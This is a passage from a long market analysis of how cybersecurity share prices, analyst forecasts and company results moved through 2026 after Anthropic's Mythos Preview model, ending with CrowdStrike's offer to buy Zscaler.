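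Tenable answered that faster discovery makes its products more necessary, because customers have more flaws to check, rank and repair. Tenable has an interest in saying so, but Forrester supports part of the argument. Many organisations have no accurate list of the software they run, and using a model to find a flaw in an accounting program doesn't show which offices have the program installed or which of their machines matter most. Tenable is more exposed where customers pay it for a list of flaws than where they pay it to decide what to fix first.

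Specialists also disagreed about Rapid7. In February, CSIS expected the company to benefit from AI code scanners because it sells tests that attack running programs, whereas Claude Code Security only reads source code. That reasoning applies less well to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic expected Glasswing participants to use for penetration testing and testing finished programs.

The replacement argument is much weaker for the largest vendors. Finding flaws is a small part of their business, and CRN added that they hold years of private data about their customers and past attacks, which a model trained on public data lacks. That data is a real advantage, though a customer could let an AI company's agents read its own security records.

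### Why a small market share doesn't settle the matter

Berenberg's 1.2% measures what customers might spend on one kind of product. A share price depends on profits for many years ahead, and a standard formula shows why the two can move very differently:

P = C/(r − g)

A company's value today, P, is the sum of what its future cash for shareholders is worth now. If the company will produce C in cash next year, that amount grows at a yearly rate g forever, and investors demand a yearly return r, then next year's cash is worth C/(1 + r) today, the following year's is worth C(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. These add up to P = C/(r − g) if g is smaller than r.

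Suppose r is 9% and g is 5%. The company is then worth 25 times next year's cash (1/0.04). If investors lower g to 4.8%, the multiple drops to about 23.8 (1/0.042), and the price falls by about 4.8%. These inputs are illustrative.

| Expected growth | Multiple of next year's cash | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 25.0 | n/a |
| 4.87% | 24.2 | −3.1% |
| 4.8% | 23.8 | −4.8% |
| 4.5% | 22.2 | −11.1% |

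The BUG fund fell 4.5% on 27 March, or about 3.1% after adjusting for the market. In the example, cutting expected growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points is enough to cause a loss of that size, even though no customer has cancelled a subscription and next year's cash is unchanged. Even after ten years of slower growth, the company's yearly cash would be only 1.9% lower than investors first expected.

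Lost sales have a smaller effect. If AI companies took over application security completely and a typical vendor's cash flow fell permanently by 1.2%, its share price would also fall by 1.2%, about a quarter of BUG's loss. Berenberg's figure is a good argument against selling because of code scanners alone, but not against selling because of slightly slower expected growth across the whole industry.

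The formula doesn't show that the sellers were right, either. Nobody can forecast growth to within 0.2 points, so the same arithmetic could justify almost any fall. Raising r from 9% to 9.2% has the same effect as lowering g by 0.2 points. Bond yields were rising on 27 March, so some of that day's sellers may have wanted a higher return rather than expected slower growth.

The effect is larger for shares that are expensive relative to earnings, because more of their price depends on distant profits. A Bloomberg article published on Advisor Perspectives (2026) on the day of the official announcement put CrowdStrike at 78 times expected earnings, down from 128 the previous July, and Palo Alto Networks at 42 times. Ryan Isherwood, chief investment officer of Significance Capital Management, said in the article that it would take a few years to learn whether AI had disrupted growth, and that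 until then "the risk is impossible to disprove".

Software shares in general had fallen much as the formula describes. In mid-April the index behind the IGV software fund stood at about 21 times expected earnings, compared with almost 40 the previous July, according to a second Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives (2026). Yet analysts had raised their forecast for 2027 profit growth at software and services companies from 15.7% at the end of February to 16.5% by April. Investors either didn't believe these forecasts or were worried about later years.

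### Lower prices

AI could also hurt a security company without replacing its product, if customers would no longer pay as much for it. Moadel called this the main concern in *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit* on 27 March, writing that Mythos could "commoditize" what the established companies charge premium prices for. In a commodity market, the products are so alike that buyers choose mainly on price. But he mistook Mythos, a general-purpose model, for a security product that might automate detecting and responding to attacks.

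Penetration testing is a better example. Forrester says these staged break-ins usually cost between $20,000 and $120,000, largely because few people are good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview made that skill less scarce, so Forrester expected testing firms to lose revenue unless they charged for other work, such as explaining the findings or managing the repairs.

Forrester's analysts warned, however, that a security department running the models itself might pay as much as before, or more, because of the cost of tokens, and that a testing firm using them would pass the cost on. The published prices suggest this is too pessimistic for small jobs. At Mythos Preview's rates, $20,000 would pay for reading a million tokens of code and writing 100,000 tokens about it more than 500 times. A real search would read the same code many times, and somebody would still have to check the results, but testing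 prices could still fall considerably.

Mark Schmehl, who runs two large Canadian funds at Fidelity, applies the price argument to all software. In Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse* (2026), he says software companies earned high margins because good programmers were scarce and expensive. AI makes code easier to write and copy, so he expects the companies to become more like utilities, with less control over their prices and lower valuations. He still sees bargains among companies that use software to support a sturdier business, as Shopify does with payments.

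The AI companies may have trouble keeping their own prices up. Morningstar also quotes Dennis Lynch of Morgan Stanley's Counterpoint Global, who found the leading models largely interchangeable and wondered why users would stay loyal to any of them. GQG Partners, another fund manager, argued that AI companies could become low-margin suppliers while established software firms build the models into their products and keep most of the profit. A security company that can choose among several good models would keep most of the profit in this way, as long as its competitors don't pass the savings on to customers.

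Schmehl's argument is also weaker for firms such as CrowdStrike than for ordinary software makers. A competitor could use AI to write an endpoint sensor cheaply, but it would not have CrowdStrike's records of past attacks, and customers might hesitate to put an untried program on every machine they own.

### Attackers with better tools

The leaked draft had warned of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) raised the question for shareholders of how well security products would protect anyone once AI became good at finding the gaps in them.

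Known flaws are dangerous too, because a patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old code. Forrester expected attackers to use AI to turn patches into exploits at scale, and thought companies could no longer wait 30 days to install an update. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, said the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk "from months to minutes", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Mythos Triggers Cybersecurity Race* (2026).

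Stephens, an American investment bank, thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion from this danger. On the day of the first fall, it argued that the "cyber capabilities" in the draft referred to what attackers might do with the model, not to the model replacing security products (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Stephens called AI a "cyber threat accelerant" that would lead to more attacks and therefore more demand for protection. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova report that its analyst Todd Weller considered the fall a chance to buy.

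Several others agreed. Shrenik Kothari of Baird called the fall "another burst of irrational fear", and Rob Owens of the investment bank Piper Sandler expected companies to spend billions on securing their AI systems, according to Advisor Perspectives. ARK Invest, a fund manager, described Project Glasswing as good for security companies and singled out CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Rubrik, which helps customers recover their data after an attack. Chkhikvadze and Clode (2026), fund managers at Janus Henderson, made a similar case in June in *Project Glasswing and Mythos*, and added that companies would need identity products to control what their AI agents could open.

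More attacks would probably raise total spending on security, but a particular vendor could still lose. Advisor Perspectives reports that hackers had already used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. Bloomberg's reporter offered this as a reason for customers to buy more protection, and it may well be one, but a customer whose firewall was breached might buy that protection from a different vendor. The vendors' own code has flaws too. Palo Alto later said it had used Mythos to find seven times as many flaws in its products as it usually finds in a month, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter about the security industry.

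One of these arguments hurt JFrog's shares and another helped them. The shares fell by a quarter in February on the news of Claude Code Security. They rose 17% in March, their best month since November, after attackers tampered with software components that many developers use. Analysts thought the attacks made JFrog's security products more valuable, and Howard Ma of the investment bank Guggenheim expected AI agents to make such attacks more common.

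The case for extra spending is strongest for runtime products, because they can work before a patch arrives. Forrester recommended "virtual patching", in which a firewall blocks the traffic that would trigger a known flaw. In the invented case, the firewall would block invoices with overlong customer names until each office had updated its accounting program. Endpoint software may also catch new exploits, because it watches for suspicious behaviour. In March, however, nobody outside a small group could test how well either kind of product would work against Mythos.

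Maliarenko and Saifutdinova report that on the day of the fall, Peter Weed, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expected Anthropic to limit what hackers could do with the model. He considered such limits the minimum for this kind of product. Anthropic did restrict access in April, but it could not restrict other developers' models.

### AI companies that sell security

An AI company can take revenue from a security company without having the best product. Forrester had made this point about code scanners in February, after Anthropic included one in existing Claude subscriptions. It compared the move with Microsoft adding its endpoint product, Defender, to company-wide licences. When a customer's separate security contract comes up for renewal, the finance director can then ask why the company is paying for similar software twice.

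This argument applies to far more than the 1.2% of the market in Berenberg's estimate. Forrester expected AI companies to move on to sorting security alerts and detecting attacks, which is the main business of firms such as CrowdStrike. Bloomberg's reporter, writing on Advisor Perspectives, also accepted that AI developers might launch close copies of existing services, even if customers needed more security overall. Even the investment firm Wedbush, which dismissed the February fall as "AI Ghost Trade fears", expected OpenAI and others to follow Anthropic into security.

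Microsoft's record supports both sides. Resilient Cyber puts Microsoft's security business at $37 billion, more than those of CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Zscaler combined, so bundling can clearly bring in a lot of money. But a large bundled competitor doesn't necessarily ruin the specialists. CrowdStrike's recurring revenue was still growing at 24% a year in May 2026, despite years of competition from Microsoft.

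Forrester also doubted that Anthropic wanted to dominate application security. Companies hesitate to use model-written code they don't trust, so Anthropic had good reason to offer a scanner just to sell more Claude Code. If that was the aim, it had less reason to build a firewall or an identity service.

Another obstacle is that many customers want somebody independent to watch their AI systems. Resilient Cyber argues that no compliance officer in a regulated industry would let an AI company supervise itself. Customers also use models from several developers, and each developer's tool might cover only that developer's models. In May Anthropic gave outside security companies a way to monitor customers' use of Claude. Wiz, which specialises in cloud security, could then show its customers how their staff were using Claude, and Cyera could check whether staff were giving it confidential data.

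These partnerships created new business for security companies, but Anthropic could later compete with them. Resilient Cyber, which is mostly optimistic, calls the choice between partner and competitor "a roadmap decision, not a permanent state". If Anthropic decided to sell its own monitoring tools, vendors that had built products around its system would depend on a competitor.

### What joining Glasswing proves

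CRN asked why CrowdStrike and Palo Alto would have joined Project Glasswing if the model threatened their existence. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic was helping to give defenders "the superior stack", according to CRN's report on the fall of 9 April.

However, a company might join whether or not the model threatened it. If Mythos was harmless to its business, joining gave it a powerful tool for finding flaws in its own products. If Mythos was dangerous, refusing would not have removed the threat. Its competitors would have repaired their products first, and it would have learned less about what attackers might soon be able to do.

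Suppose, for illustration, that a security company would join with a probability of 95% if the model posed no threat to its business and 90% if it did. For someone who considered the two cases equally likely, seeing the company join would raise the probability of no threat from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Joining would be strong evidence of no threat only if threatened companies usually refused, and it is hard to see why they would.

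Later events support this reading. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and security vendors were rushing to get the best models into their products. Anthropic had just expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Axios concluded that AI companies now helped decide which defenders got the most advanced tools. Vendors therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with these companies, whatever they thought about future competition.

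Forrester used the partnership to argue almost the opposite of what CRN did. It said twelve companies, many of them competitors, would not have joined forces if older methods could have dealt with the flaws Mythos was finding. Forrester was describing the danger to software, while CRN was describing the danger to security companies' profits, so they could both be right. Forrester also called Anthropic the most important partner for every security company, at least until another developer had an equally capable model. It said vendors that failed to agree clear terms with Anthropic would have "dependency without influence".

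A partner can therefore be better off than a company that stayed out, but worse off than if nobody had built the model. The commercial terms would be better evidence of which side gained, particularly whether they allowed a vendor to build Mythos into products for its own customers.

### Zscaler and the investors who stayed away

Some of the selling in April had little to do with Mythos. On 9 April Gray Powell, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, lowered his rating on Zscaler from "buy" to "neutral" and removed it from the firm's list of top picks. The financial news site Parameter reported that he had spoken to five industry contacts the week before. They thought demand was fairly steady for now, but most were cautious about the next six to twelve months.

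Barchart (2026) sets out Powell's reasons, nearly all of which concern ordinary competition. Zscaler was finding it harder to win new customers, and his contacts named Cloudflare and Netskope as the strongest rivals. Firewall makers had become better at selling their existing customers a cloud service like Zscaler's. Some of Zscaler's newer products got mixed or poor reviews, and the company was still losing money. His contacts now expected growth in the mid-teens, when around 30% had seemed likely.

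Powell cut BTIG's estimate of Zscaler's annual recurring revenue for the 2027 financial year to $4.355 billion, about 2% below the average forecast of $4.447 billion. Zscaler's shares fell 11.4% that day. A 2% difference in one year's revenue can't justify a fall that large by itself, but growth at half the expected rate could. Five contacts are a small sample, though, and other analysts still had an average price target of about $233, roughly 90% above the share price. Cloudflare, which Powell had named as one of the companies taking business from Zscaler, also fell that day, by 8.6%, so investors were evidently selling for other reasons too.

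Other bears avoided software without trying to identify which companies AI would hurt. Suresh (2026) reports in *NOW, SNOW, ZS, INTU Stocks Plummet* that John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, was keeping his holdings low until investors' mood improved. He was confident that some software companies would survive, but also that there would be "many losers". Ben Reitzes of Melius Research went further and told investors to avoid companies that sell software by subscription. He took Anthropic's newly reported sales rate of $30 billion a year as a sign that AI was already replacing both software and labour. He preferred hardware, such as semiconductors.

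Brad Conger, chief investment officer at Hirtle Callaghan, normally likes cheap shares, and software shares had become cheap. But the more time his firm spent on the industry, the less certain the industry looked. He told Bloomberg that he was "not interested in finding a bottom", according to Advisor Perspectives. Berenberg's distinction between code scanners and firewalls would not have helped him much, because he could accept it and still not know what the next model would do.

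Emily Roland of Manulife John Hancock Investments disagreed in the same article. She thought it was premature to expect AI to destroy every software company and said "the fear has gotten ahead of the fundamentals". The profit forecasts supported her view, as they had risen while share prices fell. But the forecasts covered only the next year or two, and Conger's doubts were about how quickly the technology might change after that.

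Investors treated security companies somewhat better than other software companies. In early April BUG was down 15% for the year, about half the 31% loss on an index of subscription software companies, according to Advisor Perspectives. Isherwood, whose firm held shares in Palo Alto, preferred security companies to the rest of the software industry, calling them "the best house in a bad neighborhood", but he doubted they would regain their former high valuations.

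## May to December 2026: the recovery and the split between companies

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks recovered from the second fall within two weeks. Security shares as a whole took longer, and the BUG fund was still down about 10% for the year at the end of April. It then gained 37% in May, its best month since its launch in 2019, according to a Bloomberg article published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) on 2 June.

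### The May rally

The recovery had begun before May. The BUG fund closed at $23.30 on 10 April, and Bloomberg's figures imply a price of about $27.35 at the end of April, 17% higher. By 21 May, shares in twelve of the fund's companies had risen more than 20% since the start of the month, according to Benzinga.

| Company or fund | Main business | May, up to the 21st | Whole of May |
|---|---|---|---|
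| Fortinet | Network, chiefly firewalls | +54.2% | n/a |
| CrowdStrike | Endpoint | +45.9% | +64% |
| Akamai | Website delivery and protection | +39.4% | n/a |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network | +37.6% | +57% |
| Zscaler | Network | +33.5% | n/a |
| SailPoint | Identity | +31.2% | n/a |
| Gen Digital | Consumer antivirus | +29.6% | n/a |
| SentinelOne | Endpoint | +26.9% | n/a |
| Rubrik | Data recovery | +25.8% | n/a |
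| Rapid7 | Detection; vulnerability management | +23.9% | n/a |
| Tenable | Vulnerability management | +22.1% | n/a |
| Okta | Identity | +20.9% | n/a |
| BUG | Fund | +26.1% | +37% |

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had their best months ever. Bloomberg Law put the cybersecurity rally at $280 billion (*AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms*, 2026). Even Rapid7 and Tenable, which analysts had considered among the most exposed to Mythos, gained more than 20% in three weeks.

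The rally looks less remarkable when measured from January. By early June BUG was up 23% for the year, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 was up 21%. Security shares had fallen behind and then caught up. The IGV software fund, by contrast, was still down 1.3%. Investors had often sold security and software shares together in the spring, but by June they were treating them as different industries.

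### Fortinet's results and the new story about demand

Fortinet's results, published in early May, gave investors their first hard evidence. First-quarter revenue was $1.85 billion and adjusted earnings were 82 cents a share, while analysts had expected $1.73 billion and about 62 cents. Billings, the total amount a company invoices in a period, rose 31% from a year earlier. If a customer pays $300,000 up front for a three-year subscription, the company counts it all as billings immediately but records only $100,000 of revenue a year. Fast growth in billings is therefore a sign of future revenue.

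Fortinet also raised its billings forecast for the year, and its shares rose 20% the next day. BTIG, the brokerage that had downgraded Zscaler in April, upgraded Fortinet within 48 hours, and at least six other firms followed, according to Benzinga.

These figures are weak evidence of how Mythos affected demand. Fortinet's quarter ended on 31 March, five days after the leak and a week before Anthropic officially announced the model, so almost none of the billings could have come from customers frightened by it. Management attributed the better forecast to the building of AI data centres, which need firewalls whether or not AI models are good at hacking.

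Investors nevertheless drew a wider conclusion. Jordan Klein, a managing director at Mizuho Securities, told Bloomberg that people had realised Mythos would not stop customers buying security and "actually could create more demand". Stephens and others had argued this on the day of the leak, but few investors listened. Klein also thought Fortinet's report had brought buyers back because similar companies might do equally well. Luke Rahbari, whose fund owned Palo Alto shares, thought the leading companies might even raise prices, whereas investors had feared the opposite in March.

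The second part of the new story concerned AI agents. Benzinga cites research by Palo Alto that machines and AI agents already outnumber human employees by about 82 to 1 in large organisations. Each needs an identity and permissions, so customers should need more identity products. Palo Alto had a reason to publicise that figure, because it had just bought the identity company CyberArk. The share prices also don't fit the argument very well. Okta, the best-known identity specialist, had the smallest gain of Benzinga's twelve companies, though SailPoint did better.

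In early May, investors had strong results from one company and a plausible theory about all the others. Zscaler and CrowdStrike soon reported results that tested the theory.

### Zscaler's fall

In late May Zscaler forecast less revenue than analysts had expected, and its shares fell 32% the next day, their largest one-day fall ever. Rallies' *CrowdStrike stock falls 3.4% after Google AI launch* adds that Zscaler had also lowered its forecast for free cash flow. The shares had gained a third between the end of April and 21 May. If they then moved little before the results, the fall left them about 9% below their price at the end of April.

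Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence gave two explanations. Zscaler had no product for managing the identities of AI agents, which may have kept it from winning larger orders. It was also keeping less of its existing customers' spending, because Palo Alto and Fortinet offered similar network services as part of a bundle.

The second explanation closely resembles the April warning from BTIG's Gray Powell, which proved right within seven weeks. Zscaler was losing business to other security companies, including some that investors had sold alongside it in March. Neither analyst described an AI model making Zscaler's product unnecessary.

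By 2 June more than a third of the 30 companies in BUG were down for the year, although the fund was up 23%. Zscaler, Rapid7 and Digital Arts, a Japanese maker of web filters, had fallen the most, by between 36% and 46%. Joseph Gallo of Jefferies wrote that investors preferred large platform vendors because customers were moving to fewer suppliers and because the big companies seemed better able to survive competition from AI.

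### 4 June: a 7% fall on good results

CrowdStrike published its results for February to April on 3 June. Revenue grew by 25.6%, calculated from the half-year accounts in its August results, compared with the 23% analysts had expected. George Kurtz, the chief executive, described "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries" since the launch of Project Glasswing. The next day the shares fell 7%, according to the Reuters story *CrowdStrike shares fall as 'Mythos moment' fails to cheer investors* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Palo Alto lost 3.3% and Netskope 16.3%.

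Reuters blamed the drop in CrowdStrike's shares on forecasts for the current quarter that fell short of what investors wanted. Some analysts thought shareholders were simply taking profits after a rise of about 90% since the previous results in March.

A share price already reflects what buyers expect. If they expect a company's new business to grow by 40% and the company forecasts 30%, the price falls even though the company is doing well, because buyers paid for faster growth. CrowdStrike's own forecast was probably close to 30%. Vellante (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge*, says that the new business CrowdStrike later won beat the top of its forecast by more than $45 million. The top of the forecast was therefore at most $288 million, about 30% more than the new business it won a year earlier.

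Share prices had risen much faster than profit forecasts. Between early April and early June, CrowdStrike's shares went from 78 to 138 times expected annual earnings, and Palo Alto's went from 42 to 69 times. CrowdStrike's market value of nearly $190 billion in early June was equivalent to about $186 a share, adjusted for the four-for-one split later that month. That was about 87% above its price of $99.65 the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If earnings forecasts had stayed the same, the higher multiple alone would have produced a gain of 77%. The two multiples come from different data providers, so this comparison is approximate, but analysts had clearly not raised their profit forecasts by anything like 87%.

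The high multiple also made the shares more sensitive to small disappointments. In the formula P = C/(r − g), a multiple of 138 means that the return investors require (r) exceeds the growth they expect (g) by only 0.72 percentage points. The table shows the effect of a 0.05-point drop in expected growth. For simplicity, it treats earnings as cash for shareholders (C).

| Multiple of next year's earnings | Multiple after the change | Change in price |
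|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.7 | −1.2% |
| 78 | 75.1 | −3.8% |
| 138 | 129.1 | −6.5% |

A change of opinion that would have lowered CrowdStrike's share price by less than 4% in April could therefore lower it by about 6.5% in June, nearly the whole of that day's fall. Under the same formula, a multiple of 138 and a required return of 9% imply growth of almost 8.3% a year forever. No company can grow that fast forever, so buyers must have been counting on much faster growth for a decade or more, followed by a slowdown.

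Five days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. If investors still had the fears they had in March, this should have been worse news than the leak. Any damage was temporary, since CrowdStrike's shares closed on 20 November about 23% above their 3 June price.

### CrowdStrike before and after April

Share prices reflect what investors expect, but company accounts can show whether customers changed their spending. The most useful figure for CrowdStrike is net new annual recurring revenue (ARR), the change in the yearly value of its subscriptions during a quarter. If a company sells $8 million of new annual subscriptions in a quarter and loses $2 million to cancellations, its net new ARR is $6 million. A change in demand shows up in net new ARR well before it has much effect on total revenue.

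| Quarter ended | Net new ARR | Change on a year earlier | Total ARR | Growth in total ARR | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $221m | n/a | $4.66bn | 20% | n/a |
| October 2025 | $265m | +73% | $4.92bn | 23% | 22% |
| April 2026 | n/a | n/a | $5.51bn | 24% | 26% |
| July 2026 | $333m | +51% | $5.84bn | 25% | 26% |
| October 2026 | $419m | +58% | $6.26bn | 27% | 28% |

The July and October 2025 figures come from two sets of CrowdStrike results (both 2025), except the revenue growth, which comes from Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike reports strong Q3, 22% revenue growth*. The July 2026 figures come from CrowdStrike (2026), and the April figures are calculated from the same accounts. The October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), which summarises the company's filing.

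The bears were wrong about CrowdStrike's sales in 2026. In the quarter to July, the first to fall entirely after the Mythos announcement, the company won 50% more new business than a year earlier. It had forecast that net new ARR would grow by about 28% in the financial year ending in January 2027, but raised that forecast to 34% in August and 45% in November.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Mythos. Vellante is confident that a great deal of it was. In his account, the model alarmed boards in the spring, security chiefs had to explain how exposed their companies were, and in the following quarter "chaos turned into cash for CrowdStrike". Kurtz also credited the "Mythos moment". The timing fits their explanation, but there are at least three reasons for caution.

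CrowdStrike was already recovering strongly before the leak, and its growth was speeding up. Vellante counts four consecutive quarters of accelerating ARR growth up to July 2026, the first two of which ended before the leak. Net new ARR grew by 73% in the quarter to October 2025, faster than in either of the quarters after Mythos. A weak comparison probably raised that figure, because the same quarter of 2024 came just after a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world.

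A change in how CrowdStrike sells also helped. Under a contract called Falcon Flex, a customer commits to spending a set amount and can then add products without negotiating each one. Customers who had adopted Flex accounted for $2.29 billion of ARR in July 2026, about double the amount a year earlier. Kurtz said in November that growth had accelerated as customers moved more of their security onto CrowdStrike through Flex. Fear may well have led some customers to sign Flex contracts, so the two explanations overlap, but Flex was already growing quickly in 2025.

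Products made specifically to protect AI systems were still a small business. Falcon Guardian, which monitors customers' AI agents, passed $100 million of ARR shortly after the October quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St. CrowdStrike's total ARR had grown by $1.34 billion over the year, so Guardian can account for at most about 7% of the increase. If AI raised demand by much more than that, most of the added demand was for the endpoint, cloud and identity products that CrowdStrike already sold.

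CrowdStrike also tends to beat its own forecasts. In August it predicted that ARR would grow by about $346 million in the next quarter, roughly 31% more than the increase a year earlier, and then reported growth of $419 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) notes that the company's earnings had beaten analysts' estimates for ten quarters in a row. That run began long before Mythos, so a result above forecast is weak evidence of a sudden change in demand.

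CrowdStrike's profits for the October quarter were good or tiny, depending on the measure. Adjusted earnings were 34 cents a share, up from 24 cents. Older press reports give the earlier figure as 96 cents because they predate the share split. Under standard accounting rules, the company earned $24.9 million on revenue of $1.58 billion. The adjusted figure is higher mainly because it leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which came to $399 million in the July quarter, including related taxes.

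### Zscaler and the companies that find flaws

Zscaler kept growing after its shares fell in May, though more slowly than CrowdStrike. In the quarter to October, its revenue rose 20% to $949 million and its ARR rose 21% to $3.88 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Zscaler agrees to be acquired by CrowdStrike* (2026). Its ARR grew by $111 million, or 2.9%, during the quarter, compared with 7.2% for CrowdStrike in the same period.

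On these results, Powell's caution in April looks justified so far. He forecast ARR of $4.355 billion for July 2027, about 15% more than the $3.77 billion Zscaler had a year earlier. Zscaler would have to add an average of $158 million in each of the remaining three quarters to reach that figure, and $188 million to reach the other analysts' average forecast. It added $111 million in the first quarter, though software companies often sell most at the end of their financial year. Growth of 21% is still far from the collapse that a one-day fall of a third in the share price might suggest.

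The case that Berenberg and Forrester had made against vulnerability-management companies such as Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 is harder to judge. Rapid7's share price seems to support it. The shares rose 24% in May but were still down at least 36% for the year by June, among the three worst performers in BUG. They must have lost nearly half their value before the May rise, unless most of the fall came in the last days of that month.

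Rapid7 is a poor test of the theory. Its larger business is detection and response, where it competes with CrowdStrike, so it may have suffered for the same reason as Zscaler. Tenable depends much more on vulnerability management. If investors had mainly been worried about AI finding flaws, Tenable should have done worse than Rapid7, yet it was not among the three worst.

Tenable may also face competition from larger security companies, a threat that few people discussed in March. It had argued that customers would need more help deciding which flaws to fix first once AI found so many of them. On 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks to do much the same job. Its partners, including Accenture, EY, IBM and OpenAI, promised to assess, rank and repair the flaws that AI models were finding. In August CrowdStrike extended the service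 to smaller businesses and agreed to buy technology from XM Cyber, which maps the routes an attacker could take through a network. Even if demand for this work grows as Tenable predicted, the larger companies could take much of it.

### AI developers as suppliers and competitors

The fear that AI companies would sell security themselves partly came true. In late May Google launched AI Threat Defense, which combines its Gemini models and its code-repair tool, CodeMender, with two security businesses, Wiz and Mandiant. Google advertises it for detecting threats as well as fixing flaws, so it goes well beyond Claude Code Security, the code scanner Anthropic launched in February. Yet CrowdStrike's shares fell only 3.4% that day, compared with about 17% over the two days after Claude Code Security launched. Part of the 3.4% fall was due to Zscaler's collapse, which was dragging down the whole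 industry at the same time. Rallies reports that the investment firm Wedbush raised its price target for CrowdStrike from $550 to $700.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic took on new roles as a supplier and a sales channel for CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2026) announced on the 2nd that it would run GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model adapted for security work, on its platform, and would protect customers who use OpenAI's Codex coding agents. Hours later it put its products on Anthropic's marketplace, according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout*. Customers that have already committed to spending money with Anthropic can use some of that money to buy CrowdStrike's software.

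This helps CrowdStrike in the short run. It can choose between models from competing developers, as GQG Partners had predicted software companies would, and customers can buy its products with money they have already set aside for AI. The risk is that two potential competitors now supply part of its product and handle some of its sales. OpenAI will learn which security tasks its model does well, and Anthropic will learn who buys CrowdStrike's products. As far as the announcements show, neither had to agree to stay out of the security business in return.

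### CrowdStrike's offer for Zscaler

On Monday 23 November CrowdStrike said it would buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike snaps up Zscaler in US$44B deal as cyber threats mount* (2026) calls it the largest cybersecurity acquisition on record. Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs. That was worth $260.41 at the previous Friday's closing price, a 34% premium, according to Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026). In April, after BTIG's downgrade, a Zscaler share had cost $122.21.

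CrowdStrike gave AI agents as one reason for the purchase. Its sensor protects the machine an agent runs on, while Zscaler controls which applications and data the agent can reach over the network. There were also commercial reasons. About 8,000 of Zscaler's customers don't yet buy from CrowdStrike, and Zscaler, which had been losing business to companies that sold a bundle, would now be part of one.

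The terms reflected a wide gap in how investors valued the two companies. Before the offer, CrowdStrike's market value of $235 billion was about 37 times its ARR, while Zscaler's was about 8 times. CrowdStrike was growing only modestly faster, at 27% a year against 21%. Because its shares were valued so much more highly, Zscaler's owners would receive 15.9% of the combined company while contributing 38% of its recurring revenue.

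CrowdStrike's shares fell after it announced the Zscaler deal, even though it published record October results the same morning. They were down 7.8% at $211.60 before the market opened, according to The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026), and by Wednesday 25 November they had fallen to $209.30, 8.8% below Friday's close. This was the second time in six months that the shares had dropped after strong results. The problem in June was their high price, but this time shareholders had to consider the new shares CrowdStrike would issue, the difficulty of combining two large companies, and the chance that competition regulators would object.

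Zscaler's shares traded at $235.50 before the open, well below the $260.41 offer, mostly because its owners would be paid in CrowdStrike shares, which had just lost about 7%. That drop reduced the offer's value to about $242. Reuters attributed the gap to the regulatory risk, but Zscaler traded within 3% of the reduced value, which suggests that investors were not very worried about that risk.

### Returns since the leak

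CrowdStrike shares closed at $92.40, adjusted for the split, on 27 March, the day after the leak. By 25 November they had risen 127% from that price and 113% from the close on 26 March, the last before Fortune's articles.

Most of that gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue. CrowdStrike's share price rose 134% between 26 March and 20 November, while its ARR grew by about 14% between the end of April and the end of October. Investors were paying more because they expected growth to stay fast for years. The 2026 accounts can't confirm that expectation, just as the 2025 accounts couldn't confirm the fears in March.

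The table adjusts CrowdStrike's prices for the split. Its 3 June price is estimated from the company's market value, and Zscaler's November price is calculated from the terms of the offer. The figures for BUG are estimates based on its gain for the year. Zscaler's return is measured from 9 April, after its shares had already fallen 11.4% that day, which makes it look better in comparison with the others.

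| Company or fund | Period | Starting price | Final price | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 26 March to 10 April | $98.16 | $94.76 | −3.5% |
| CrowdStrike | 26 March to 3 June | $98.16 | about $186 | about +90% |
| CrowdStrike | 26 March to 20 November | $98.16 | $229.44 | +134% |
| CrowdStrike | 26 March to 25 November | $98.16 | $209.30 | +113% |
| Zscaler | 9 April to 20 November | $122.21 | about $194 | about +59% |
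| BUG | 26 March to 1 June | $24.24 to $25.19 | about $37.50 | +49% to +55% |

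## April to November 2026: what the model changed in finding and fixing flaws

Many of the investors who sold security shares in the spring believed that AI would transform the search for software flaws and replace the people and products that do it now. By November, there was better evidence about that belief from independent tests of Mythos Preview, public records of flaws and a study of the companies that had early access. The recovery in share prices doesn't settle the question, because investors can be wrong when they buy as well as when they sell. The evidence showed that flaws had become much cheaper to find, but people were still working to find them, and checking and fixing flaws had become the hard part.

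### Doubts in April

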